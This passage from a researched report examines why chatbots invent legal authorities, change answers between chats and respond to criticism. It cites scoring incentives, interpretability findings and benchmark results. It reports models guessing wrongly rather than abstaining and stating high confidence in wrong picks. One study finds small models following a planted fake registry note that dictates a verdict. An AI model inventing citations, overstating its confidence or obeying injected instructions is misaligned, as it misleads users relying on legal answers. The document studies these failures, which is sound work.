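After pretraining, developers train a model to answer questions, and they could also teach it to say when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

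Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is correct. On such a test, answering has an expected score of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and abstaining has a score of 0. Answering is better whenever p is above zero, so a model with a 5% chance of naming the right case should name one. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs k points. The expected score for answering becomes p − k(1 − p), which is positive only when

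p > k / (1 + k).

With a penalty of 9, that is 9/10, and guessing pays only above 90% confidence.

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −8.5 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −3.0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Of ten popular language model tests they examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades each reply from 1 to 10, and under the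 rubric an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Demir's results show how such scoring ranks models in law. Besides chat models, he tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option and write no text. When he removed the correct holding from the options, one of them, pplx-decider, picked a wrong holding in 56.5% of cases, and another, Jev, in 30.1%. Yet pplx-decider scores nine points higher on accuracy over the whole test, because Jev also declined to answer about a quarter of the questions that did have a correct option. A lawyer might prefer either model, depending on how much worse a wrong citation is for her than having to look up an answer the model could have given. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of that ratio.

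The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but its role in causing hallucinations is less certain. A test score is different from the signal that developers train on, and the 2025 paper contains no experiment in which a model invented less after being trained under penalties. Developers also use training to discourage invention. Google's report on Gemma 2, a family of small open models, mentions training examples that encourage refusals, added to reduce hallucinations.

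### How a model recognises a name

Researchers have looked inside models for the mechanism behind such refusals. At each token, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder breaks that list into a sum of a few recurring components, and researchers then examine which texts activate each component. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this method to two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

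Some components were active almost exclusively on known names and others on unknown ones, across all four categories. "Michael Jordan" activated the known-name kind, and the misspelt "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name kind. These components also affected what the model wrote. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name component in the smaller Gemma chat model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing that component sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name component led the model to supply details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. In the unaltered model, the parts that fetch facts about a name attended less to unknown names than to known ones.

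Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model, yes or no, whether it was sure it knew a name. It leaned towards yes even for unfamiliar names. A model can thus contain a signal that a name is unfamiliar and still give the wrong answer when a user asks whether it knows the name.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The base model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The chatbot version apologised and said it could find no record of such a sportsman. In the chatbot, a group of "can't answer" components appears to be active by default, and components for known names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. Batkin's name doesn't trigger this suppression. When the researchers activated the known-name components on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random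 sport, sometimes chess.

The same work includes an example similar to a false legal citation. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Asked for one by Josh Batson, who is less well known, it declined. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-name components, which held back the refusal even though the model could not name a paper of his. When the researchers suppressed those components strongly enough, Haiku also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

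A request for legal authority may well trigger the same failure. Lee's question would have contained familiar things, such as New York and workers' compensation, and no unfamiliar name to set off a refusal. The model introduced the unfamiliar name, *Bourguignon*, after it had begun to answer. Another experiment in the Transformer Circuits Thread suggests that this may be too late to refuse. When a trick prompt got Haiku to start an answer it was trained to refuse, the model tended to finish the sentence before refusing, apparently because of pressure to stay grammatical and consistent. A citation is usually part of a single sentence, so the model may complete it before it can refuse.

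All of this is extrapolation, since neither team tested case names. A name like *Smith v. Jones* consists of common surnames, which may look familiar in any combination. The components also measure knowledge imperfectly. Anthropic's researchers had to intervene at strengths well above the model's normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name components did not by itself make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. According to an August 2025 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, role-playing as a child raised the activity of an "I don't know" component even though the model could answer the question.

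### Choosing a holding when none is right

Demir's test with blanked-out holdings let models abstain explicitly by choosing a sixth option, "none", which was correct in the 1,670 items from which he had removed the right holding. He replaced each removed holding with the most similarly worded holding from another test item, so the replacements looked about as plausible as the ordinary wrong options.

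In one item, a court cites *In re Bernal* when declining to create a remedy that only seems fairer in hindsight. All six chat models chose a holding from a different case, about claims and remedies raised too late. Three of the four decision models correctly chose "none".

| Model (% of items) | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right | Right holding from the citation alone |
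|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8 | 4.2 | 74.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6 | 7.0 | 46.6 |
| Mistral Small | 65.1 | 7.7 | 41.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1 | 2.6 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6 | 2.1 | 34.7 |
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1 | 26.2 | 45.3 |

The last column repeats the memory test described above. Gemini scored highest on that test and made the fewest wrong picks among the chat models. Memory alone does not explain the ranking, though, because Claude Haiku 5.5 recognised more holdings than GLM 5.3 Flash but picked a wrong one far more often.

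Demir attributes the wrong picks to training that rewards answers over abstentions. His experiment cannot confirm this, because "none" is one of the options and earns full marks when it is right, so avoiding it does not raise a model's score. Either the models misidentified the similar holdings as correct, or they kept a tendency to pick an answer that they had learned from tests where abstaining never earns marks.

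In a pilot run on 1,000 items, Demir also asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence. When it picked a holding even though none was correct, its stated confidence averaged 91%. A model that treated that figure as accurate would still have answered under a penalty of 9.

### Whether better training or reasoning solves the problem

One objection is that all this describes weak or outdated models. Demir's chat models were mostly small and cheap, and they ran at low settings for reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes out before it answers.

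In principle, the objection is sound. The theorem about singletons applies to calibrated base models, and a finished chatbot need not be one. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the paper, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It also says that greater accuracy will not eliminate them, since some questions have no available answer at any size of model. A chatbot limited to a fixed list of cases would also avoid hallucinating, but it would be of little use to someone with an unusual problem.

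Training changes how often a model abstains, but it can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Before any special training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose "none" in 58.1% of the items that had a right holding and picked a wrong holding in 21.8% of those that did not. Demir then trained it on 10,000 items with the correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 43.6% to 74.9% and its needless abstentions fell to 7.2%, but its wrong picks rose to 38.1%. The model had become much better at telling the two kinds of item apart, but also much more likely to pick a holding in either kind.

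Reasoning helps when the answer can be worked out. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts at counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Reasoning cannot produce a page number that the model never memorised. It could help the model recognise that it lacks the information and abstain, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Demir cites AbstentionBench, in which Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) found across twenty datasets that training for reasoning can make abstention worse. He also cites a legal experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025), in which most models produced arguments that had no factual basis in the case, despite instructions to stop when there was none.

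Hallucination rates vary widely among larger models. The website Live in the Future relays figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for three leading models from earlier in 2026: 86% for GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Artificial Analysis counts only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so the rate measures how often the model guesses wrongly instead of abstaining, not its overall accuracy. The figures are second-hand, the questions were not specifically legal, and newer models have since replaced all three. Still, they suggest that a strong model with plenty of reasoning can often guess instead of abstaining, and that developers can reduce this considerably.

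Users can ask a chatbot to abstain when it doesn't know, with mixed results. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A numerical threshold worked better in Demir's pilot, where treating every GPT-6 Luna answer with a stated confidence below 90% as an abstention substantially reduced its wrong picks. But Demir points out that such a threshold has to be set using questions whose answers someone already knows, and a person asking a chatbot for a case has no such set of questions.

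## Why the same legal question draws different authorities

A person who asks a chatbot for a case has no list of correct answers to check against, but she can ask again and compare. If the second answer cites a different case, one of the two is often wrong. But both cases can be sound, and a chatbot can also give the same false answer every time.

### Kinds of inconsistency

People use "inconsistency" to mean four things. A chatbot may cite different authorities when a user repeats a question word for word, or when she rewords it. It may reverse its answer later in the conversation, or give a single answer whose authorities contradict each other or the conclusion. All four differ from disagreement in the law itself, and from choosing among several sound cases that support the same rule.

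Most of the examples below concern the New York employee who asks whether she can sue over a discriminatory transfer. Under *Muldrow*, she does not have to show significant harm. The last example concerns a lawyer who wants authority against citing invented cases.

| Situation | Example | Is something wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Same words, new chat | *Muldrow* in one chat, the old test from *Vega* in the other | Yes, the *Vega* test is outdated |
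| New wording | "Can I sue?" brings *Muldrow*; "How much harm must I prove?" brings *Vega* | Yes, the *Vega* test is outdated |
| Later in the same chat | *Muldrow* at first, *Vega* after "Are you sure?" | Yes, the second reply is worse |
| Within one answer | "You need not show significant harm", with *Vega* as the authority | Yes, *Vega* required more |
| Courts disagree | In 2023, the Second Circuit's test for one user and another circuit's for the next | Not necessarily |
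| Several cases for one rule | *Mata v. Avianca* in one chat, *Park v. Kim* in the other | No |

In the second example, the new wording may not have caused the change, because the first wording might also have produced *Vega* on another try. To find out, the employee would have to ask each version several times. In the third example, the model's second reply responded to a different input, because its context now included her objection.

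Before *Muldrow*, the federal appeals courts disagreed about how much harm a transferred worker had to show. The Second Circuit applied the *Vega* test, while the District of Columbia Circuit had stopped requiring proof of tangible harm in 2022. A chatbot that gave each rule to a different user would have described real law both times, although only the Second Circuit's rule bound a trial court in New York. A good answer would have given both rules and explained which one applied. Such questions are hard for AI systems. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests agents, which are models that search and read over many steps. Their answers passed every grading criterion on 20.4% of the questions that involved several or conflicting authorities, compared with 29.9% of the others. This gap appeared for every model.

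The last row of the table is harmless because the cases agree. The court in *Mata* called the use of fabricated citations "an abuse of the adversary system". Liu and colleagues note that *Park v. Kim* and a 2025 California decision, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, both quote *Mata* on this. Mik argues that identical questions should produce identical answers, but she accepts that more than one answer may be viable where the law allows several approaches. Someone still has to read each answer to find out whether it is viable.

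### Why identical questions get different answers

Much of the variation comes from the random choice of tokens. Developers control it with a setting called temperature, T. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, the system picks that token with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

Suppose the model is about to name a case against invented citations, and gives "Mata" a probability of 50%, "Park" 30% and "Noland" 20%. At a temperature of 1, the system uses these probabilities unchanged, and two fresh answers will name different cases 62% of the time. At 0.5, the probabilities become about 66%, 24% and 11%, and the two answers will differ half the time. At 0, the system always takes the most probable token, so it should name *Mata* every time. Chat apps usually don't let users change the temperature.

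Even at a temperature of 0, the output can vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model performs a huge number of such additions, and a tiny difference can decide which of two almost equally probable tokens it picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

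Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, suggest this as one possible cause. They also suggest that providers may send identical requests to servers with slightly different hardware, or split the work between processors in varying order. They could not test these explanations because the models they studied are proprietary.

To measure how often the variation changes a legal conclusion, the researchers took 500 federal appeals cases in which one judge had dissented, so each had serious arguments on both sides. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each party, and changed the names because the models had almost certainly seen the published opinions in training. The researchers then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro which party should win, repeating each question 20 times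 in identical words at temperature 0. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of the 20 answers differed from the rest.

| Model | Unstable on (% of questions) | Agreed with the court (% of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4 | 46.4 |

A user who asks the same question twice would get different answers less often than the middle column suggests. If a model names one party 95% of the time, two answers will differ in about 10% of attempts, and many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini were nearly this one-sided. With a split of 14 to 6, two answers would differ 42% of the time. The researchers also tested o1 on 50 of the questions, though they could not lower its temperature from 1. It was unstable on 14 of them (28%), so it was probably more stable than GPT-4o despite the added randomness.

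A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them, so instability in this experiment does not imply hallucination. The answers differed in the weight they gave each argument. In one commercial speech case, for example, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than the state's interest required, which is a matter of judgement. Easier questions would probably produce fewer reversals.

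The experiment also recorded only the winning party, not the authorities cited. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) comes closer to measuring how those vary. In that study, a model twice listed the legal issues in a set of tax judgments, along with the legal references for each. It found 78 issues in one run and 83 in the other, with about 63 in common. For the matching issues, the references overlapped by around 74%. The model was given the judgments, so this variation did not come from gaps in its memory. The two runs agreed with each other about as well as the model agreed with human experts.

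Newer models still vary at temperature 0. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models each marked the same 15 items from Thai bar exam essays three times. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested models grading non-legal answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

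### How much the wording matters

A reworded question gives the model a different context, which changes the probabilities before any random choice, sometimes by more than the difference in wording justifies. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a contractor wanted his insurer to cover an injury on an in-ground trampoline he had installed, and the dispute depended on whether installing it was "landscaping". One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked chatbots what the word ordinarily means.

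Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether such answers stay consistent when the question is reworded. They took 138 insurance scenarios, wrote nine versions of the question for each, and gave them to 15 models. One version asks whether John is covered, "yes or no", and another reverses this to "no or yes". Others ask whether he is *not* covered, or whether the model agrees with the statement that he is. The policy and the facts stay the same, so a consistent model that answers yes to the plain question should answer no to the negated one. The researchers found that slight changes of format could lead to very different conclusions, and they warn that a party to a lawsuit could choose the wording that suits its case. Fourteen of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the other was GPT-4. The researchers also measured only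 the probability that each model gave to "yes" or "no" as its first word. A current chatbot that reasons before it answers may do better.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested five small open models on European human rights cases. Rewording the question without changing the facts or the legal authority changed between 13.8% and 23.3% of a model's verdicts, or only four to seven of about 30. The models were much more sensitive to a fake registry note, added to the facts, that directed them to find that the state had violated the applicant's rights. They complied in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases.

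Repeating a question in the same words will not reveal this kind of sensitivity. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested Qwen-3.5-9B, another small open model, on 30 questions about contracts, asking each question three times in each of four request set-ups. The model's answers agreed every time within each set-up, but 24 of 90 answers changed between two of the set-ups. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) likewise found that a model used as a judge can become more consistent when a request is repeated while becoming less consistent when it is reworded.

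### When the authority and the conclusion do not match

A contradiction inside one answer is easier to study in a legal system based on codes, where researchers can identify in advance which provision governs a question. Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, gave four models 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar exams and asked for step-by-step reasoning, but not for citations. The models cited statutes anyway. On the criminal law questions, 24.0% to 42.4% of responses chose the right option but did not cite the governing provision, and 15.2% to 21.7% cited that provision but chose the wrong option. In the second group, a user who looked up the citation would find a real and relevant law, and might trust the wrong answer more.

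Some of the missing authorities are less serious than they look. A response counts as a miss if it cites no law, or if it instead cites a different provision with some bearing on the question. A model can also answer multiple-choice questions by eliminating the wrong options without knowing the rule. Even so, across civil and criminal law, 18.0% to 41.0% of responses gave the right answer but cited only other provisions.

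Liao then added a sentence to the civil law questions, telling the models that they could leave out the article number if they were unsure. The share of responses that cited an article fell to about 5% for Gemma, Llama and GPT-4o-mini, from between 70.7% and 89.7%, while their accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points. Qwen still cited an article in 57.3% of its responses. Since the first three models were about as accurate with far fewer citations, a model that gives the same answer with different statutes in two chats may have added the statutes to a conclusion that did not depend on them. Liao's experiment measured only what the models wrote, so it cannot show how they reached their answers.

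### Asking about a source in separate chats

Detectives question witnesses separately because people who invent a story tend to differ on the details. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues applied this idea to books and articles on computer science in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023). They asked six models for 1,000 titles each and searched Bing for exact matches. GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles, and the worst model, a version of Llama 2, 76.7%. The method does not depend on these models, which are now obsolete.

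The researchers compared two ways of checking whether a title was real without a search. In a direct query, they asked the model ten times whether the work existed and calculated the share of yes answers. In an indirect query, they asked in three separate sessions who wrote it and measured how much the author lists overlapped. They judged each method by the probability that a real title would score higher than an invented one, where 0.5 is chance. For GPT-4, the simplest direct query scored 0.887 and the indirect query 0.878. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the indirect query worked better.

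The indirect query failed when a false title resembled a real one. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it gave its authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The opposite error also occurred when a model could name a real work but not its authors.

A user could try the same with a case by opening three new chats and asking in each what happened in the case. The chats must be separate because the model could repeat its earlier answer within a single conversation. Questions about the judge would probably make many real cases look invented, since GPT-4 named the wrong judge for most real opinions in the tests by Dahl and colleagues. Invented cases can also borrow a famous party's name, just as false titles can resemble real ones.

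### Semantic entropy

Comparing answers by their wording would exaggerate the disagreement, because a model can state one rule in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare meanings instead. They sample several answers to one question, with randomness on, and use a second model to group them. Two answers go into the same group if each one implies the other. The simplest version of the score, semantic entropy, is

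SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c.

Suppose that a user asks ten times for a case and groups the answers by the case they name. If all ten name the same case, there is one group with a share of 1, and

SE = −1 × ln 1 = 0.

If four answers name one case, three name another and three name a third, then

SE = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.36 ≈ 1.09 nats.

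A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten different cases would give the maximum entropy, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and school mathematics, with ten answers per question. On average, a wrong answer had a higher score than a right one 79% of the time. Without grouping the answers by meaning, this happened 69% of the time. None of the questions were legal, and the models (versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral) are old.

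In law, a high score can be a false alarm. If the three cases in the example are *Mata*, *Park v. Kim* and *Noland*, the score is 1.09 even though every citation is sound. The same ten answers would score 0 if they were grouped by the rule they support. The user therefore has to ask a question with only one right answer, such as what *Park v. Kim* decided about the lawyer's conduct. Even then, answers can be grouped wrongly. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave the full date of a television service's launch and others gave only the year. The method put them in separate groups, so the difference counted as uncertainty although there was no real disagreement.

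### The same false answer every time

A low score is more dangerous, because users may take it as proof that the answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and they state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong. If a chatbot gives the old test from *Vega* or names the same invented case ten times out of ten, the score is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. A low temperature makes such agreement more likely without making the answer more accurate. In the contract test, Qwen gave the same answer in all twelve attempts on 20 of the 30 questions, and four of those answers were wrong.

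The clearest legal evidence comes from a recheck of older data. For questions about holdings, Dahl and colleagues had labelled an answer a hallucination only if it contradicted a second answer from the same model. Liu and colleagues took one answer for each of 300 cases, favouring answers not labelled hallucinations. Of these, 115 had passed because the two answers agreed, and 185 had failed. Liu and colleagues checked all 300 against Westlaw and confirmed only 42 as correct.

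Even if all 42 correct answers were among the 115 that had passed, at least 73 of those 115, or 63%, were false despite the agreement. Comparing outputs had flagged 62% of the sample, while the true error rate was 86%. Dahl and colleagues had presented their figure as a minimum, and the recheck shows how far below the truth such a minimum can be. The recheck does not give an error rate for today's chatbots, because the answers came from 2023 models and Liu and colleagues did not choose those answers at random. Comparing two outputs is also a weaker test than comparing ten, though more samples would not expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

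Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's figures support the same conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was by far the most consistent of their three main models, yet it agreed with the court little more than half the time. It must therefore have sided with the losing party in all 20 answers on at least 185 of the 500 questions. The judges had disagreed in every case, so these answers were not necessarily errors of law, but the model's consistency was a poor guide to how the court had ruled.

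Asking a second chatbot is not an independent check either. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that any two of their three main models agreed with each other on 70% to 79% of answers, far more often than any of them agreed with the court. They suggest that the models learned from similar legal texts, or that the summaries favoured one side. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) found a similar pattern in academic writing, where different models' citations overlapped about twice as often as expected by chance. Two chatbots may name the same case because both learned it from a real source, or because they share the same mistake.

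## How criticism can improve a legal answer

When two chats name different cases for the same point, the user knows that something may be wrong, but not which answer to trust. The obvious next step is to object, and within months of ChatGPT's release, people who knew the law noticed that this could turn a wrong answer into a right one. Researchers have since measured when this happens. Criticism works much better when it identifies the error than when it only expresses doubt, though most of the careful measurements come from tasks outside law.

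### Early tests with Supreme Court questions

In January 2023 SCOTUSblog, a news site about the US Supreme Court, asked ChatGPT 50 questions about the Court's rulings, justices, history, procedure and doctrine. Romoser, in *No, Ruth Bader Ginsburg did not dissent in Obergefell* (2023), counted 21 right answers, 26 wrong ones, and three that were literally true but incomplete or potentially misleading. The marking was strict enough that ChatGPT was marked wrong for dating the first appearance of a woman before the Court to 1879 instead of 1880, although it named her correctly. The markers still missed an error, and first published a total of 22 right answers, which they corrected after a reader pointed out the mistake.

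Romoser asked further questions about two of the wrong answers. In one, ChatGPT said that President Trump had appointed two justices, Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh. Romoser suspected that it had no information about the third, Amy Coney Barrett, but it corrected itself when he cued it with her name. The model had probably learned about Barrett but not used the information. However, the cue nearly gave the answer away, so a model that had no information about her might also have agreed.

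ChatGPT had also claimed that Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, when she was in the majority. Romoser opened a new chat and asked directly whether she had dissented. ChatGPT got it wrong again, then changed its answer under further questioning. The question has only two possible answers, so at least one of the later replies must have been right, and a user who stopped at that reply would have thought the problem was solved.

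SCOTUSblog repeated the test in March 2025 with three newer OpenAI models. According to its article *We're not there to provide entertainment. We're there to decide cases* (2025), GPT-4o answered 29 questions correctly, o3-mini 36 and o1 45. The false dissent did not recur, and when the writer tried to cast doubt on a correct answer, ChatGPT replied that the writer was wrong. The article does not specify which of the three models did this. The scores may overstate the newer models' ability, because the questions, ChatGPT's original answers and SCOTUSblog's corrections had been online for two years and could have been in the training text.

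A knowledgeable user could have corrected some of the remaining errors in one sentence. The best of the three, o1, wrote that the Supreme Court had no formal ethics code, although the Court had recently adopted one and GPT-4o got this right. GPT-4o falsely attributed the remark that gives the article its title to Chief Justice John Roberts. A user who doubted that quotation would have had to check it elsewhere.

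An expert can also argue with a chatbot about whether the law makes sense. In November 2023, Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig questioned ChatGPT about the rules for Super PACs, groups that can raise unlimited money for political campaigns if they do not coordinate with the candidates. Above the Law's *Harvard Law School Professor Finds ChatGPT Invents Fake Law Less Than The Supreme Court* (2023) describes the exchange second-hand. ChatGPT described the rules accurately, but its first answer was not fully sound. Lessig challenged it and then introduced empirical evidence. The legal news site concluded that a chatbot could use new input to improve its reasoning, but worried that a chatbot that confidently repeated existing case law would discourage researchers from pressing further, as Lessig had.

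However, a good argument against a court's reasoning does not change what the court decided. If a chatbot changes its answer because of such an argument, the answer may become more persuasive but less accurate as a statement of current law.

### Questioning a model about a pasted opinion

In *AI Tools for Lawyers*, the American law professors Schwarcz and Choi (2023) advise readers not to search for a single perfect prompt. If the chatbot's answer is inadequate, they write, "tell it that it failed and why". They support this advice with sample conversations, mostly with GPT-4, but not with measurements.

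Their longest example concerns *Chipokas v. Hugg*, a 1991 decision of the Iowa Court of Appeals. Chipokas owned commercial premises, and the Huggs had signed a "Proposal to Lease" that depended on a final lease acceptable to both sides. They never signed the final lease, and Chipokas sued. He relied partly on promissory estoppel, a doctrine that can make a promise binding when someone has relied on it to their detriment.

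The user first pastes in the whole opinion and asks for its holding. GPT-4 answers that the Huggs were entitled to win without a trial, because the proposal was not a contract and promissory estoppel lacked the clear and definite agreement it requires. The user asks for a slightly longer summary, then for the promissory estoppel analysis alone. GPT-4 lists three requirements: a clear and definite agreement, reasonable reliance on it, and a finding that fairness supports enforcing it.

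From here on, the user ends every question with an instruction to quote the opinion. When the user asks what rule the court applied, GPT-4 quotes the three requirements. It explains the meaning of a clear and definite agreement by quoting a passage about a promisor who understands that the other side wants an assurance to rely on. To explain why Chipokas had no such agreement, it quotes the court's statement that the proposal was conditional and left "some details" for later negotiation.

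This answer is vague, so Schwarcz and Choi next ask which details. GPT-4 quotes a sentence that names three: an indemnity clause, a clause on who pays for repairs, and a lien that would give the landlord a claim on the tenants' property. This question is the closest to a critique, because it points to a gap in the previous answer. But when Schwarcz and Choi repeated the conversation, GPT-4 sometimes replied that the court had not specified the details, even though the sentence was in the pasted text. They therefore warn readers to be extremely wary when a model answers that a document contains nothing on a point.

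The user then asks whether anything else influenced the court's view that there was no clear and definite promise. GPT-4 answers that commercial leases are usually detailed written documents, and that Chipokas later drafted a forty-paragraph lease. Schwarcz and Choi call this answer illuminating, but it contains no quotation, although the user asked for one, and it ends with the court's finding that the proposal was not a contract, which is a separate issue from promissory estoppel. By their own standard, the user should check the answer against the opinion. The user's last two questions are whether the court also considered reliance and which precedents mattered most. GPT-4 says the court considered reliance briefly.

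Almost all of these are requests for more detail about a text the model has been given. They show how a user can work from a summary towards the exact words of a decision, but not whether GPT-4 can correct a mistake made from memory. Another of the guide's examples is closer to a test of that. Schwarcz and Choi asked GPT-4 which opinion in *United States v. Marshall*, a 1990 decision on sentences for LSD, took a pragmatic approach. It named Judge Easterbrook's majority opinion instead of Judge Posner's dissent. GPT-4 answered correctly when they asked about the case as the law professor Cass Sunstein might analyse it. The new wording added no information about the case, so the model could evidently produce the right answer without being told more. But a single success is weak evidence that the rewording helped, since the original question might also have worked on a second try.

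### How an objection changes the next answer

Chance alone can make criticism look effective. Suppose a model names the right case in 60% of fresh answers. If a user gets a wrong answer and asks again in a new chat, the second answer will be right 60% of the time without any criticism. A user who had objected first might credit the objection. To find out whether criticism helps, researchers have to compare answers revised after criticism with answers revised without it.

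When an objection has an effect, it does so by changing the context from which the model predicts its reply. It may bring out knowledge that the first answer did not use. For example, Barrett's name made text about her appointment more probable. This can work only if the model learned the information during training.

An objection can also add a missing fact or rule. Schwarcz and Choi describe a professor who borrows money and produces 15,000 bottles of barbecue sauce after a supermarket president expresses interest in selling it. The supermarket then drops the plan. They consider it better to state the three requirements for promissory estoppel in the question than to ask GPT-4 only whether the professor has a claim. With the requirements supplied, GPT-4 did not have to recall them. It applied each one to the facts and identified the clear and definite agreement as probably the hardest to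 prove.

A follow-up can narrow the question, as the request for the unresolved details in *Chipokas* did. A broad question about a long opinion has many acceptable answers, most of which leave out any given detail. Narrowing the question leaves fewer acceptable answers and makes the response easier to check.

Finally, a user can ask the model to set out its steps. Because each token depends on the text before it, the written steps affect the conclusion. Schwarcz and Choi found mixed evidence on whether this improves answers even in 2023, when developers were already rumoured to be training models to reason in steps unprompted. They see a second benefit: the user can inspect the steps and object to the one that is wrong. But the steps may not reliably record how the model reached its answer, just as the statutes in Liao's experiment may have played no part in the models' conclusions.

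### Three objections to one answer

The following example is hypothetical, and only the *Chipokas* decision in it is real. A shopkeeper in Iowa signs a proposal to lease a shop, subject to a final lease that both sides accept. She buys shelving, but the landlord then rents the shop to someone else. A chatbot tells her that she can hold him to the proposal because promissory estoppel protects anyone who relies on a promise.

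She could reply with a bare challenge, such as "Are you sure?" If the model learned Iowa's requirements well in training, it may now mention the requirement of a clear and definite agreement, which its first answer left out. It may instead repeat the first answer in firmer language, or withdraw it for a bad reason. She can't tell from the reply which of these has happened.

She could instead name the error by writing, "You haven't dealt with the condition. The proposal depended on a final lease." She needs only the document she signed to do this, not legal training. The objection directs the model to the most important fact. But the model still has to find the rule for conditional proposals, and if it works from memory, it may support a better conclusion with an invented case.

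Or she could paste in the passage in which the Iowa court explains why the proposal in *Chipokas* was too conditional to support the claim. The model can then compare her proposal with that one, and its answer should be that her claim looks weak. If she copied the passage from a reliable source, she also knows that the case exists and what the court said. She still would not know from the passage whether Iowa courts still apply the 1991 test, or whether her facts differ in a way that matters, for instance if the landlord told her to go ahead and buy the shelving.

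*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) uses a similar scale for all kinds of feedback. At the lowest level, the user says only that the answer is wrong. At the next, they point out the problem, and at the highest, they explain how to fix it.

### Revising without knowing what is wrong

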